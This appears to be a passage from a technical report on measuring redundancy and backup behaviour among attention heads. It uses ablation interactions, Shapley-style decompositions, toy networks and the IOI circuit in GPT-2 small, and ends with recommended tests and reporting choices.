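The signs of these interactions are easy to confuse. Suppose A and B are the two inputs to an OR unit. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1, so their joint interaction is +1. If B is A's entire bypass, the same four runs give an interaction of −1 between A and its bypass. The joint interaction is positive because A matters more when B is gone, while the bypass interaction is negative because A matters less when the rest of the model is clean.

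Signs are even less informative for larger groups. In the 2-out-of-3 flight-control system, losing one computer has an effect of 0, and losing two or three has an effect of 1. Each of the three pairs has an interaction of +1, so the three-way term must be −2 to bring the total to 1. This negative term corrects for counting the same failure three times and doesn't mean that the computers depend on each other in some additional way.

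A joint interaction can also make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs on the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.52.

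The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is working and push toward the wrong name once it is replaced. If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, replacing the circuit alone left "John" about 1.2 logits ahead. Replacing every head left almost no difference between the two names, as expected when no head carries information from the original sentence.

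A positive joint interaction doesn't prove overlap either. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the metric by 1.21, corrupting negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25, and corrupting both lowers it by about 0.60. These heads have opposite effects on the answer, but their joint interaction is +0.63 because head 10.7 does only half as much harm when 8.6 is corrupted. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head all have negative interactions, which is consistent with a chain in which each head depends on the other's signal.

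The clearest sign of overlap outside the IOI task comes from the early MLP layers in the year task. Hanna and colleagues described these layers as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Unlike head 10.7, both layers support the answer, so this result suggests that each can partly compensate for the other.

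### Backups that barely respond

If the backup name movers take over from the name movers, removing the name movers should make each backup more important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for all eight backups. "Growth" is a backup's joint interaction with the three name movers, which equals how much more damage removing the backup does once the name movers are gone.

| Backup | Resembles a name mover? | Growth |
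|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Yes | 0.009 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.017 |
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.097 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.028 |
| 11.9 | Partly | 0.066 |
| 10.2 | Partly | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | 0.596 |

Three of the four heads that look most like spare name movers hardly change in importance. Head 11.2, which attends preferentially to the first "John", accounts for more than half of the total growth. It lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed.

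Several differences in method help to reconcile these results with the earlier studies, which they seem to contradict. Wang and colleagues applied their 2 percent cutoff only after removing the name movers, so a head could qualify without becoming any more important. Removing the name movers could not have changed the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, and so never receive anything they write. Any growth in these two heads' importance has to come from how later parts of the model process their unchanged outputs.

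The earlier studies also looked at direct effects, whereas this table uses total effects. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight backups' combined direct contribution roughly tripled, although the logit difference changed little. Suppose one backup's direct effect triples from 0.1 to 0.3, but later heads now replace 0.2 of it if that backup is removed too. Removing the backup has a total effect of 0.1 both before and after, so its growth is zero even though its direct effect tripled. Because several backups and two suppressors can adjust, testing one backup at a time can miss what they do together.

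The replacement values differ as well. Wang and colleagues used averages over many corrupted prompts, Gong and colleagues used zeros, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used each head's output on one matching corrupted prompt. Nobody has compared all three replacements on the backups with the same prompts. Normalization is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because when Gong and colleagues froze it, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth.

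The studies agree that the name movers interact with the eight backups as a group. Gong and colleagues' figures give a joint interaction of 0.72, and the eight values in the table add up to 1.06. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since the group's interaction also includes terms for several backups at once, but both are well above zero. The studies disagree about which backups are responsible, and a backup's resemblance to a name mover is a poor guide to whether it is one of them.

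### Sharing credit between components

With so many interactions, it is tempting to summarize each component in one number. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is the usual choice. It adds the players one at a time, records how much the score rises when player $i$ joins, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi)\Big).$$

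The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the $n$ players, $P_\pi$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(P_\pi)$ is the score when only those players are active. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. Each of the three can carry information from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives eight combinations. The three shares add up to the head's total importance.

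Averaging in the Shapley value hides whether two heads are redundant. If two heads together score 1, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 whether either head alone is enough, both are needed, or each independently adds 0.5. Bouchaffra's pruning score keeps only the single and pairwise terms of a Shapley value, so it would have this problem even if it used interventions instead of entropies.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic gains

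Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the average with three numbers. Let $G(i\mid\mathcal C)$ be how much the score improves when component $i$ joins a set $\mathcal C$ of active components, while the rest of the group under study stays ablated. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= \min_{\mathcal C} G(i\mid\mathcal C),\\
R_i &= G(i\mid\varnothing)-U_i,\\
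S_i &= \max_{\mathcal C} G(i\mid\mathcal C)-G(i\mid\varnothing).
\end{aligned}$$

$U$ is the unique part, which the component contributes no matter which other components are active. $R$ is the redundant part, which it contributes alone but can lose when others are active. $S$ is the synergistic part, which it contributes only when certain others are active. The three parts add up to the component's largest gain.

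| Two heads | Gain alone | Gain with the other | Shapley | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The labels depend on starting with the whole group ablated. We could just as well start from the intact model and use the loss from removing one head in place of the gain from adding it alone. The smallest and largest gains would stay the same, but if either of two heads is enough, removing one from the intact model causes no loss. $R$ would then be 0 and $S$ would be 1, so we would label the two heads synergistic even though each can fully replace the other.

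*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) gives a different decomposition that also depends on context. It splits up the largest average change in an output that setting the inputs can cause. Suppose an OR gate has two inputs that are each on with probability $p$. Setting one input changes the average output by at most $1-p$, and setting both changes it by at most 1, so the redundant part is $1-p$ and the synergistic part is $p$. If the inputs are usually off, turning on either one is enough to turn the gate on, and 90 percent of the change is redundant at $p = 0.1$. If they are usually on, turning the gate off requires changing both, and only 10 percent is redundant at $p = 0.9$, even though an engineer would say that this second gate is the one with a working backup.

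### The three-way XOR theorem

The main theoretical argument for using three numbers is that a single score for each pair can be misleading. Many methods give each pair one signed score, in which a positive value means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues show that this reading fails when the target is the parity of three fair coin flips, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

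Knowing two of the flips doesn't help, since the third decides the answer. If any flip is missing, the model fills it in at random and is wrong half the time, for an expected squared error of 1/2. With all three flips, the error is 0. The gain from adding a flip is therefore 1/2 if the other two are already present and 0 otherwise. This gives $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1/2$ for each flip.

Neither kind of pair score works well here. Some scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, count only the interaction between the two flips on their own, which is 0. Others average the pair's interaction over the other flips that may be present. The Shapley interaction index puts half its weight on cases that include the third flip, where the interaction is 1/2 or −1/2 depending on the parity. The average is 1/4 or −1/4, so the same pair can be scored as synergistic on one input and redundant on another.

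The theorem shows that a score for two components can't properly represent an effect that needs three. This is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and Aghilar and colleagues say it isn't a universal impossibility result. Inclusion–exclusion handles the example, because its three-way term is 1/2 or −1/2 and all its pair terms are 0. The three new scores also lose information. An $S$ of 1/2 shows that a flip needs partners, but not which ones or how many.

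### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

To apply the method to a transformer, Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from five groups of the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 small on five samples of prompts with each of the 1,024 combinations of these heads active or mean-ablated.

| Head | Group | Gain alone | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
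| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

Heads 9.9 and 10.0 contribute nothing useful on their own but help when combined with the right components. Aghilar and colleagues present this as their main finding because a researcher who tested each head separately would miss these two.

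Yet head 9.9 had the largest pure effect of all 144 heads in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, which also restored one head at a time. The results differ because the two experiments restored heads differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the output that 9.9 had produced in a clean run, when the S-inhibition heads had already steered it toward "Mary". Aghilar and colleagues let the head run again on a stream without the four S-inhibition heads' signals, so it had much less information about which name to copy.

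Head 9.6 has a strongly negative $U$, meaning that alongside some set of other components it lowers the logit difference by 1.2. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to its "known role" as a backup or negative name mover. But Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as one of the three name movers, so the explanation doesn't work. The result may well be right, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that head 9.6 can work against the correct answer in a clean run.

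Aghilar and colleagues also scored pairs. For every combination of the other eight heads, they calculated how much more the two heads contribute together than separately. A pair's synergy is the largest positive value over these 256 combinations, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative one. A positive value here indicates synergy, the opposite of the sign convention for joint interactions.

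| Pair of groups | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The paper says that pairs within a group are "redundancy-dominated", but it reports more synergy than redundancy for name movers, at 0.272 compared with 0.165, and a wider gap for S-inhibition heads. In a second analysis with 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy for name movers, at 0.236 compared with 0.203. That analysis counted head 10.10 as a fourth name mover, and its list of heads differs from Wang and colleagues' circuit in three places. Together, the two analyses don't show that heads with the same function are mainly redundant.

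The result for duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 is more convincing. Their redundancy is 0.226 and their synergy is zero. Wang and colleagues had already described both heads as detecting the same repetition.

Taking the largest value over 256 combinations exaggerates how strongly a typical pair interacts. Two heads that overlap in one unusual combination and act independently in the other 255 get the same redundancy score as two that always overlap. The problem with suppressors also affects these scores. In the 26-head analysis, the pairs with the most redundancy on average combined an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same interaction and interpreted it as harm that depends on the S-inhibition heads' signal, which describes these pairs better than redundancy does.

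### The cost of testing every subset

The 1,024 combinations took about 21 minutes on a single processor. Each additional head doubles the number of combinations, so 26 heads would take about 2.6 years at the same speed. The 26-head scores therefore probably come from a sample of combinations. Sampling can miss the combination of other heads that is least favorable to a given head, which makes $U$ too high and $R$ too low. Jansma's decomposition grows even faster because it also counts redundancy between overlapping groups. It has 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three and 166 for four, and Jansma puts the practical limit at around five variables.

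A researcher who already knows which components to remove first can measure the sum of a head's interactions with them, individually and in combination, without measuring each one. Gong and colleagues proved that this sum equals the growth in the head's effect after those components are removed, which is the quantity CoAx builds on. For the three name movers and one candidate, there are seven such interactions. Measuring them separately takes 16 runs, but measuring their sum takes only four. However, positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum. Backup 10.10, for example, has an interaction of 0.050 with name mover 9.9 alone but a joint interaction of −0.015 with all three name movers.

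### What the replacement value changes

Researchers also disagree about which replacement value to use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could occur. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that no prompt produces an average activation, so mean ablation defines neither a pure effect nor an interaction with the bypass, though it still defines a joint interaction between two removed components. For the early MLPs in the year task, mean and resample ablation gave all six pairs the same sign. The sizes varied more. For example, the interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 was 0.134 with mean ablation and 0.087 with resample ablation.

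Aghilar and colleagues say that the replacement distribution is part of the definition of their scores. When they changed it for small networks trained on tabular data, $R$ and $S$ moved by about 0.1 on average. They did not report the same test for attention heads.

The scores also change with the group of heads under study, because in a larger group each head can interact with more combinations of other heads. In the same model, head 9.9's synergy rose from 0.586 in the ten-head analysis to 2.560 in the 26-head analysis. Head 9.6 had 36 times as much redundancy as synergy in the first analysis but similar amounts in the second, at 0.763 and 0.644.

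## Five small networks that test the measures

Measures of redundancy are hard to check on GPT-2 small because nobody knows in advance which heads can replace which. In a network with only two components, we can work this out by hand and then see which measures give the right answer. The five networks here and the calculations on them are original to this report.

A signal z is already in the stream and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two components write a and b, and a reader computes the output y. Each of these values has its own direction in the stream, so a later component can read z, a or b separately. Removing a component means setting its write to 0.

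| Network | a | b | y | y when z = 1 | The same without a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Adder | z | z | a + b | 2 | 1 |
| B. Saturating reader | z | z | min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 |
| C. Dormant backup | z | max(0, z − a) | a + b | 1 | 1 |
| D. Counterweight | z | −0.7a | a + b | 0.3 | 0 |
| E. Chain | z | a | b | 1 | 0 |

The output survives the loss of a only in B and C. In the adder, b is an exact copy of a, but it still contributes only its own 1. In D and E, b gets its signal from a, so it writes nothing without a.

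Each network has a rough counterpart in the IOI circuit. The name movers' logits add up as in A, and several S-inhibition heads may saturate a later head's attention as in B. C matches the usual description of a backup name mover, D resembles head 10.7, a copy suppressor, and E resembles an induction head that feeds an S-inhibition head.

### The measures side by side

All values are for z = 1, except shared information, which uses both values of z. Damage is how far y falls.

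| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Damage from removing b | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 1 |
| Damage from removing both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Joint interaction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Growth in the size of b's effect once a is gone | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Extra loss from freezing b after removing a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 |
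| Shared information about z, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The joint interaction is the damage from removing both components minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone. The growth row uses the same comparison as CoAx, the search method for backup heads, but with the size of the effect rather than its square, which doesn't change the signs.

In the intact counterweight network, a is 1 and b is −0.7, so y is 0.3. Removing a also brings b to 0, which lowers y to 0, a damage of 0.3. Removing both does the same damage. Removing only b raises y to 1, a damage of −0.7. The joint interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7. If we remove a but freeze b at −0.7, y falls to −0.7 instead of 0, an extra loss of 0.7.

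The values in the freezing row also equal self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it, because only b can respond to the loss of a. Self-repair is positive in both C and D, although b can replace a only in C.

### When ablations can't separate two networks

The saturating reader (B) and the dormant backup (C) have identical ablation results, so no measure calculated from those four runs can tell them apart. In B, b always writes 1, and the surplus doesn't affect the reader's output. In C, b writes nothing until a is ablated. Freezing b at its normal value while ablating a separates them, because the output is unchanged in B and lost entirely in C.

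Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup can look irrelevant in the intact model. Their hypothetical backup's activation stays the same when the name movers are removed, so it belongs with B and would score zero on a freezing test. The same must be true of heads 9.0 and 9.7 in GPT-2 small, because they never receive the name movers' outputs. If these heads help to compensate, they do so as in B.

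A chain can also give the same removal results as a different kind of network. Suppose a and b both copy z and the reader needs both, with y = max(0, a + b − 1). Removing a, b or both causes damage of 1, as in E. Freezing b at its old value while removing a changes the damage by 0 in this AND gate and by −1 in the chain, where it restores the output.

Combining noising and denoising still misses the backup in C. Chen and colleagues use the two methods together to find the senders of OR gates, and this works for B. But in C, removing b from a clean run does no damage, and restoring b's clean output in a corrupted run adds nothing, because that output is 0.

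### A positive interaction without a replacement

Non-additive damage can occur without redundancy, although *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which reports experiments removing groups of heads that support induction, calls it "the signature of redundancy". The counterweight has a joint interaction of 0.7, yet b can't replace a even partly. Removing b helps while a is present and does nothing once a is gone, and this difference alone makes the interaction positive.

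The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Using the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, we can compare how much three heads matter before and after the removal of the name movers:

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers | Joint interaction | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, copy suppressor | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 | −0.98 |
| 11.2, listed backup | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
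| 10.2, listed backup | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The copy suppressor has the largest joint interaction of the three, larger than the combined total for all eight listed backups. A researcher searching for backups by joint interaction would find it first. 10.2 ranks first by growth in size, which fits the idea of a component that matters little until others fail.

Head 11.2 falls between C and D. We can reproduce its numbers with b = 0.24z − 0.6a, which opposes the answer while a is present and supports it once a is gone. Growth in size is slightly negative for this head because its effect shrinks from 0.36 to 0.24, even though it changes from harmful to helpful. b's effect in both states is therefore worth reporting, along with the difference between them.

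### What recordings leave out

Shared information gives the wrong answer for three of the five networks as a test of replacement. It is zero in C, where b is a perfect backup, and at its maximum in D and E, where b can't do anything without a. The lack of an agreed measure of overlap doesn't matter here, because b either determines z completely or is constant.

No measure based only on recordings of intact runs can distinguish B from E, even if its target is y instead of z. In both networks, a, b and y all equal z on every intact run, so the recordings are identical. Yet removing a is harmless in B and destroys the output in E. This illustrates Jansma's argument that decomposing mutual information can't yield true causal insight.

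The chain is also an exception to Riedl and Rosas's argument that shared information makes a system robust. It has one bit of shared information but loses its whole output when we remove either component.

Recordings are more useful if we make them after an ablation. After we remove a, b still carries one bit about z in networks A, B and C, but none in D and E. This shows whether b has a source of its own. It doesn't show whether the reader will use what b writes, so we still need to ablate b.

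### How scoring and replacement change the answer

In the adder, a and b contribute independently. But suppose we count the output as right if it is above some threshold:

| Score for the adder | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Joint interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right if y is above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right if y is above 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The adder appears to have two interchangeable parts when the threshold is 0.5, but to need both parts when it is 1.5. Both results are correct, and someone who only needs y to exceed 0.5 can remove either one of the components. But this redundancy comes from the scoring rule, and it disappears when we measure the size of y.

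The replacement value can have an equally large effect. Suppose we replace each write with its average over both values of z. That average is 0.5 for a in all five networks, and for b it is 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.35 and 0.5, respectively.

| Joint interaction when z = 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Replace with the average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.5 |

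Averaging halves most of the interactions but removes the one in B. Two averages of 0.5 still add up to 1, which is enough to saturate the reader, so even replacing both components with their averages does no damage. The same ablation is also misleading on inputs where z = 0. One average raises y from 0 to 0.5 and two raise it to 1, so the saturating reader looks like an adder.

### Four choices to report

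These examples suggest that a claim about redundancy should specify the reader, the output measure, the replacement value and the set of components removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the metric or the reference distribution.

Two writes that are redundant for one component may not be redundant for another, so a study of the final answer should not claim that two heads are redundant for every component that reads their outputs.

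A graded score such as the logit difference is the safest output measure to start with. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to confirming a result than to exploring. Different graded scores can still give different results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that probability gave much more relative weight to the last token of the subject's name than the logit difference did. For one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference.

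Removing a signal and replacing it with an opposite one are also different experiments. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a decision can flip under every single replacement but under no single removal. Suppose a model answers "no" when its score is negative and "yes" when it is positive, and two components contribute −0.5 each, for a score of −1. Removing either contribution leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing either with +1 from an input with the opposite answer gives +0.5, so the answer becomes "yes".

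Only some findings depend on the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. By contrast, when Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zeros, averages, resampled outputs and random noise, the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. They compared only the rankings, not how much each backup's effect grew.

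The set of removed components needs to be stated because a backup may respond only when several components are gone. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing a listed backup lowered the logit difference by 0.046 on average in the intact model. The average drop rose to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after one, two and three name movers were removed. Similarly, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that in models where two neurons carry much of the answer, weakening both slightly could move later units by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone. This is probably because when only one neuron is weakened, the other still supplies part of the signal.

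### Which tests to run, and in what order

1. **Run the four ablation conditions.** Compare the intact model with runs that lack a, b and both. Report all three damages, because the joint interaction alone hides their signs.
2. **Freeze b.** Remove a again and hold b at its intact output. This is still useful when the joint interaction is near zero, since two opposite interactions can cancel.
3. **Check whether b has its own source.** With a removed, change the input and see whether b's write still follows the signal.
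4. **Repeat with other settings.** Use a second replacement value, a fixed normalization factor and a different set of prompts. Compare a and b with control components from the same layers.

The first two tests take five runs and are enough to separate all five networks:

| Joint interaction | Extra loss from freezing b | b's effect in the intact model | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Any | The contributions add (A) |
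| Positive | Near zero | Small | The reader or the score levels off (B) |
| Positive | Positive | Near zero | b is a dormant backup (C) |
| Positive | Positive | Opposes the answer | b is a counterweight (D) |
| Negative | Negative | Supports the answer | b passes on a's signal (E) |
| Negative | Near zero | Supports the answer | The reader needs both |

The third test checks the explanation. A dormant backup should still follow the signal when a is absent, while a pure counterweight should not. If b opposes the answer at first and then supports it, as head 11.2 does, it is a mixture of the two, and both effects are worth reporting.

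In resample ablation, if the replacement for b comes from different random prompts when a is present and when a is removed, part of the measured interaction is just the difference between the prompts. Gong and colleagues therefore drew one replacement for each head and used it in both conditions. Fixing the normalization also raised the AUC of their search from 0.941 to 0.983.

Testing every pair of heads is feasible in a small model. For GPT-2 small, it requires one intact run, 144 single removals and 10,296 double removals. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, this would take about three and a half minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it would take about a day. Testing all triples would take almost three hours even in GPT-2 small, so for groups larger than pairs, a researcher usually has to use what is already known about the task to choose which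 heads to remove.

### A direct test of replacement

Another option is to remove one component and turn up another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, removed one attention head, multiplied the output of another head in the same layer by whatever factor worked best, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$S_{a\to b} = 1 - \frac{\text{damage without } a \text{, after rescaling } b}{\text{damage without } a}.$$

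A score of 1 means that b can fully replace a after rescaling. The adder scores 1 because doubling b restores the output. If we extend the test to later components and let b recompute, the counterweight and the chain score 0, because multiplying a write of 0 by any factor still gives 0. The score is undefined for B and C, where removing a does no damage. A study that reports only the average score would therefore leave out the networks that already compensate perfectly.

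In vision transformers, the similarity between two heads barely predicted whether one could replace the other. The rank correlation with the replacement score was 0.02 for similarity of attention patterns and 0.01 for similarity of outputs. The score also depended on which head replaced the other, with a median difference of 0.08 between the two directions.

The best substitute for a head changed from image to image. The most common choice among five candidates was best for only 31 percent of 32 images, close to the roughly 29 percent expected if the best one were random for each image. After a mild color change, the best substitute stayed the same 83 percent of the time, so the choice isn't just noise. It seems to depend on the image, which is a reason to look at individual inputs before averaging.

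The search also gives higher scores to models with more candidates. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best substitute undid 44 percent of the damage on average, but only 27 percent when each head had two candidates. Reports of a replacement score should therefore include the number of candidates and, ideally, a test of the chosen substitute on new inputs.

### Where real models differ

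The toy networks have private channels, which a transformer mostly lacks. On a single prompt, one transformer head can add to another head's contribution for one reader, saturate a second reader and suppress a third component. Several of the six explanations in the table can therefore apply to the same head at once.

Zero is also a natural value in the toy networks, because a and b are both 0 whenever z is 0. A real head may never write zero, and its average can be unusual too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compared the averages used in mean ablation for two name movers with each head's values on pairs of matching sentences. The average fell outside the range between the two values for 8 percent of pairs for head 9.9 and 40 percent for head 9.6. Mean ablation was therefore a moderate change for head 9.9 but often an extreme one for head 9.6.

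The toy networks differ most from the IOI circuit in how many components can respond. Freezing b removes all self-repair in the toy networks. In the IOI circuit, freezing the eight listed backups removed only about a quarter of the repair, and freezing some other sets of eight heads removed more. These reductions aren't separate shares of the repair, because the sets overlap and the remaining heads can respond when others are frozen.

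Testing components in pairs may also give the wrong impression of a group. If b can replace either a or c, both pairs pass a replacement test, but b may not be able to replace a and c at once. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* therefore tested whole groups in the last layer of a vision transformer with 12 heads. Keeping only the best three heads in that layer gave an accuracy of 81.5 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for the full model. Finding them meant trying all 220 possible groups of three and comparing each with the full model's output, which is practical for one layer but not for a whole network.
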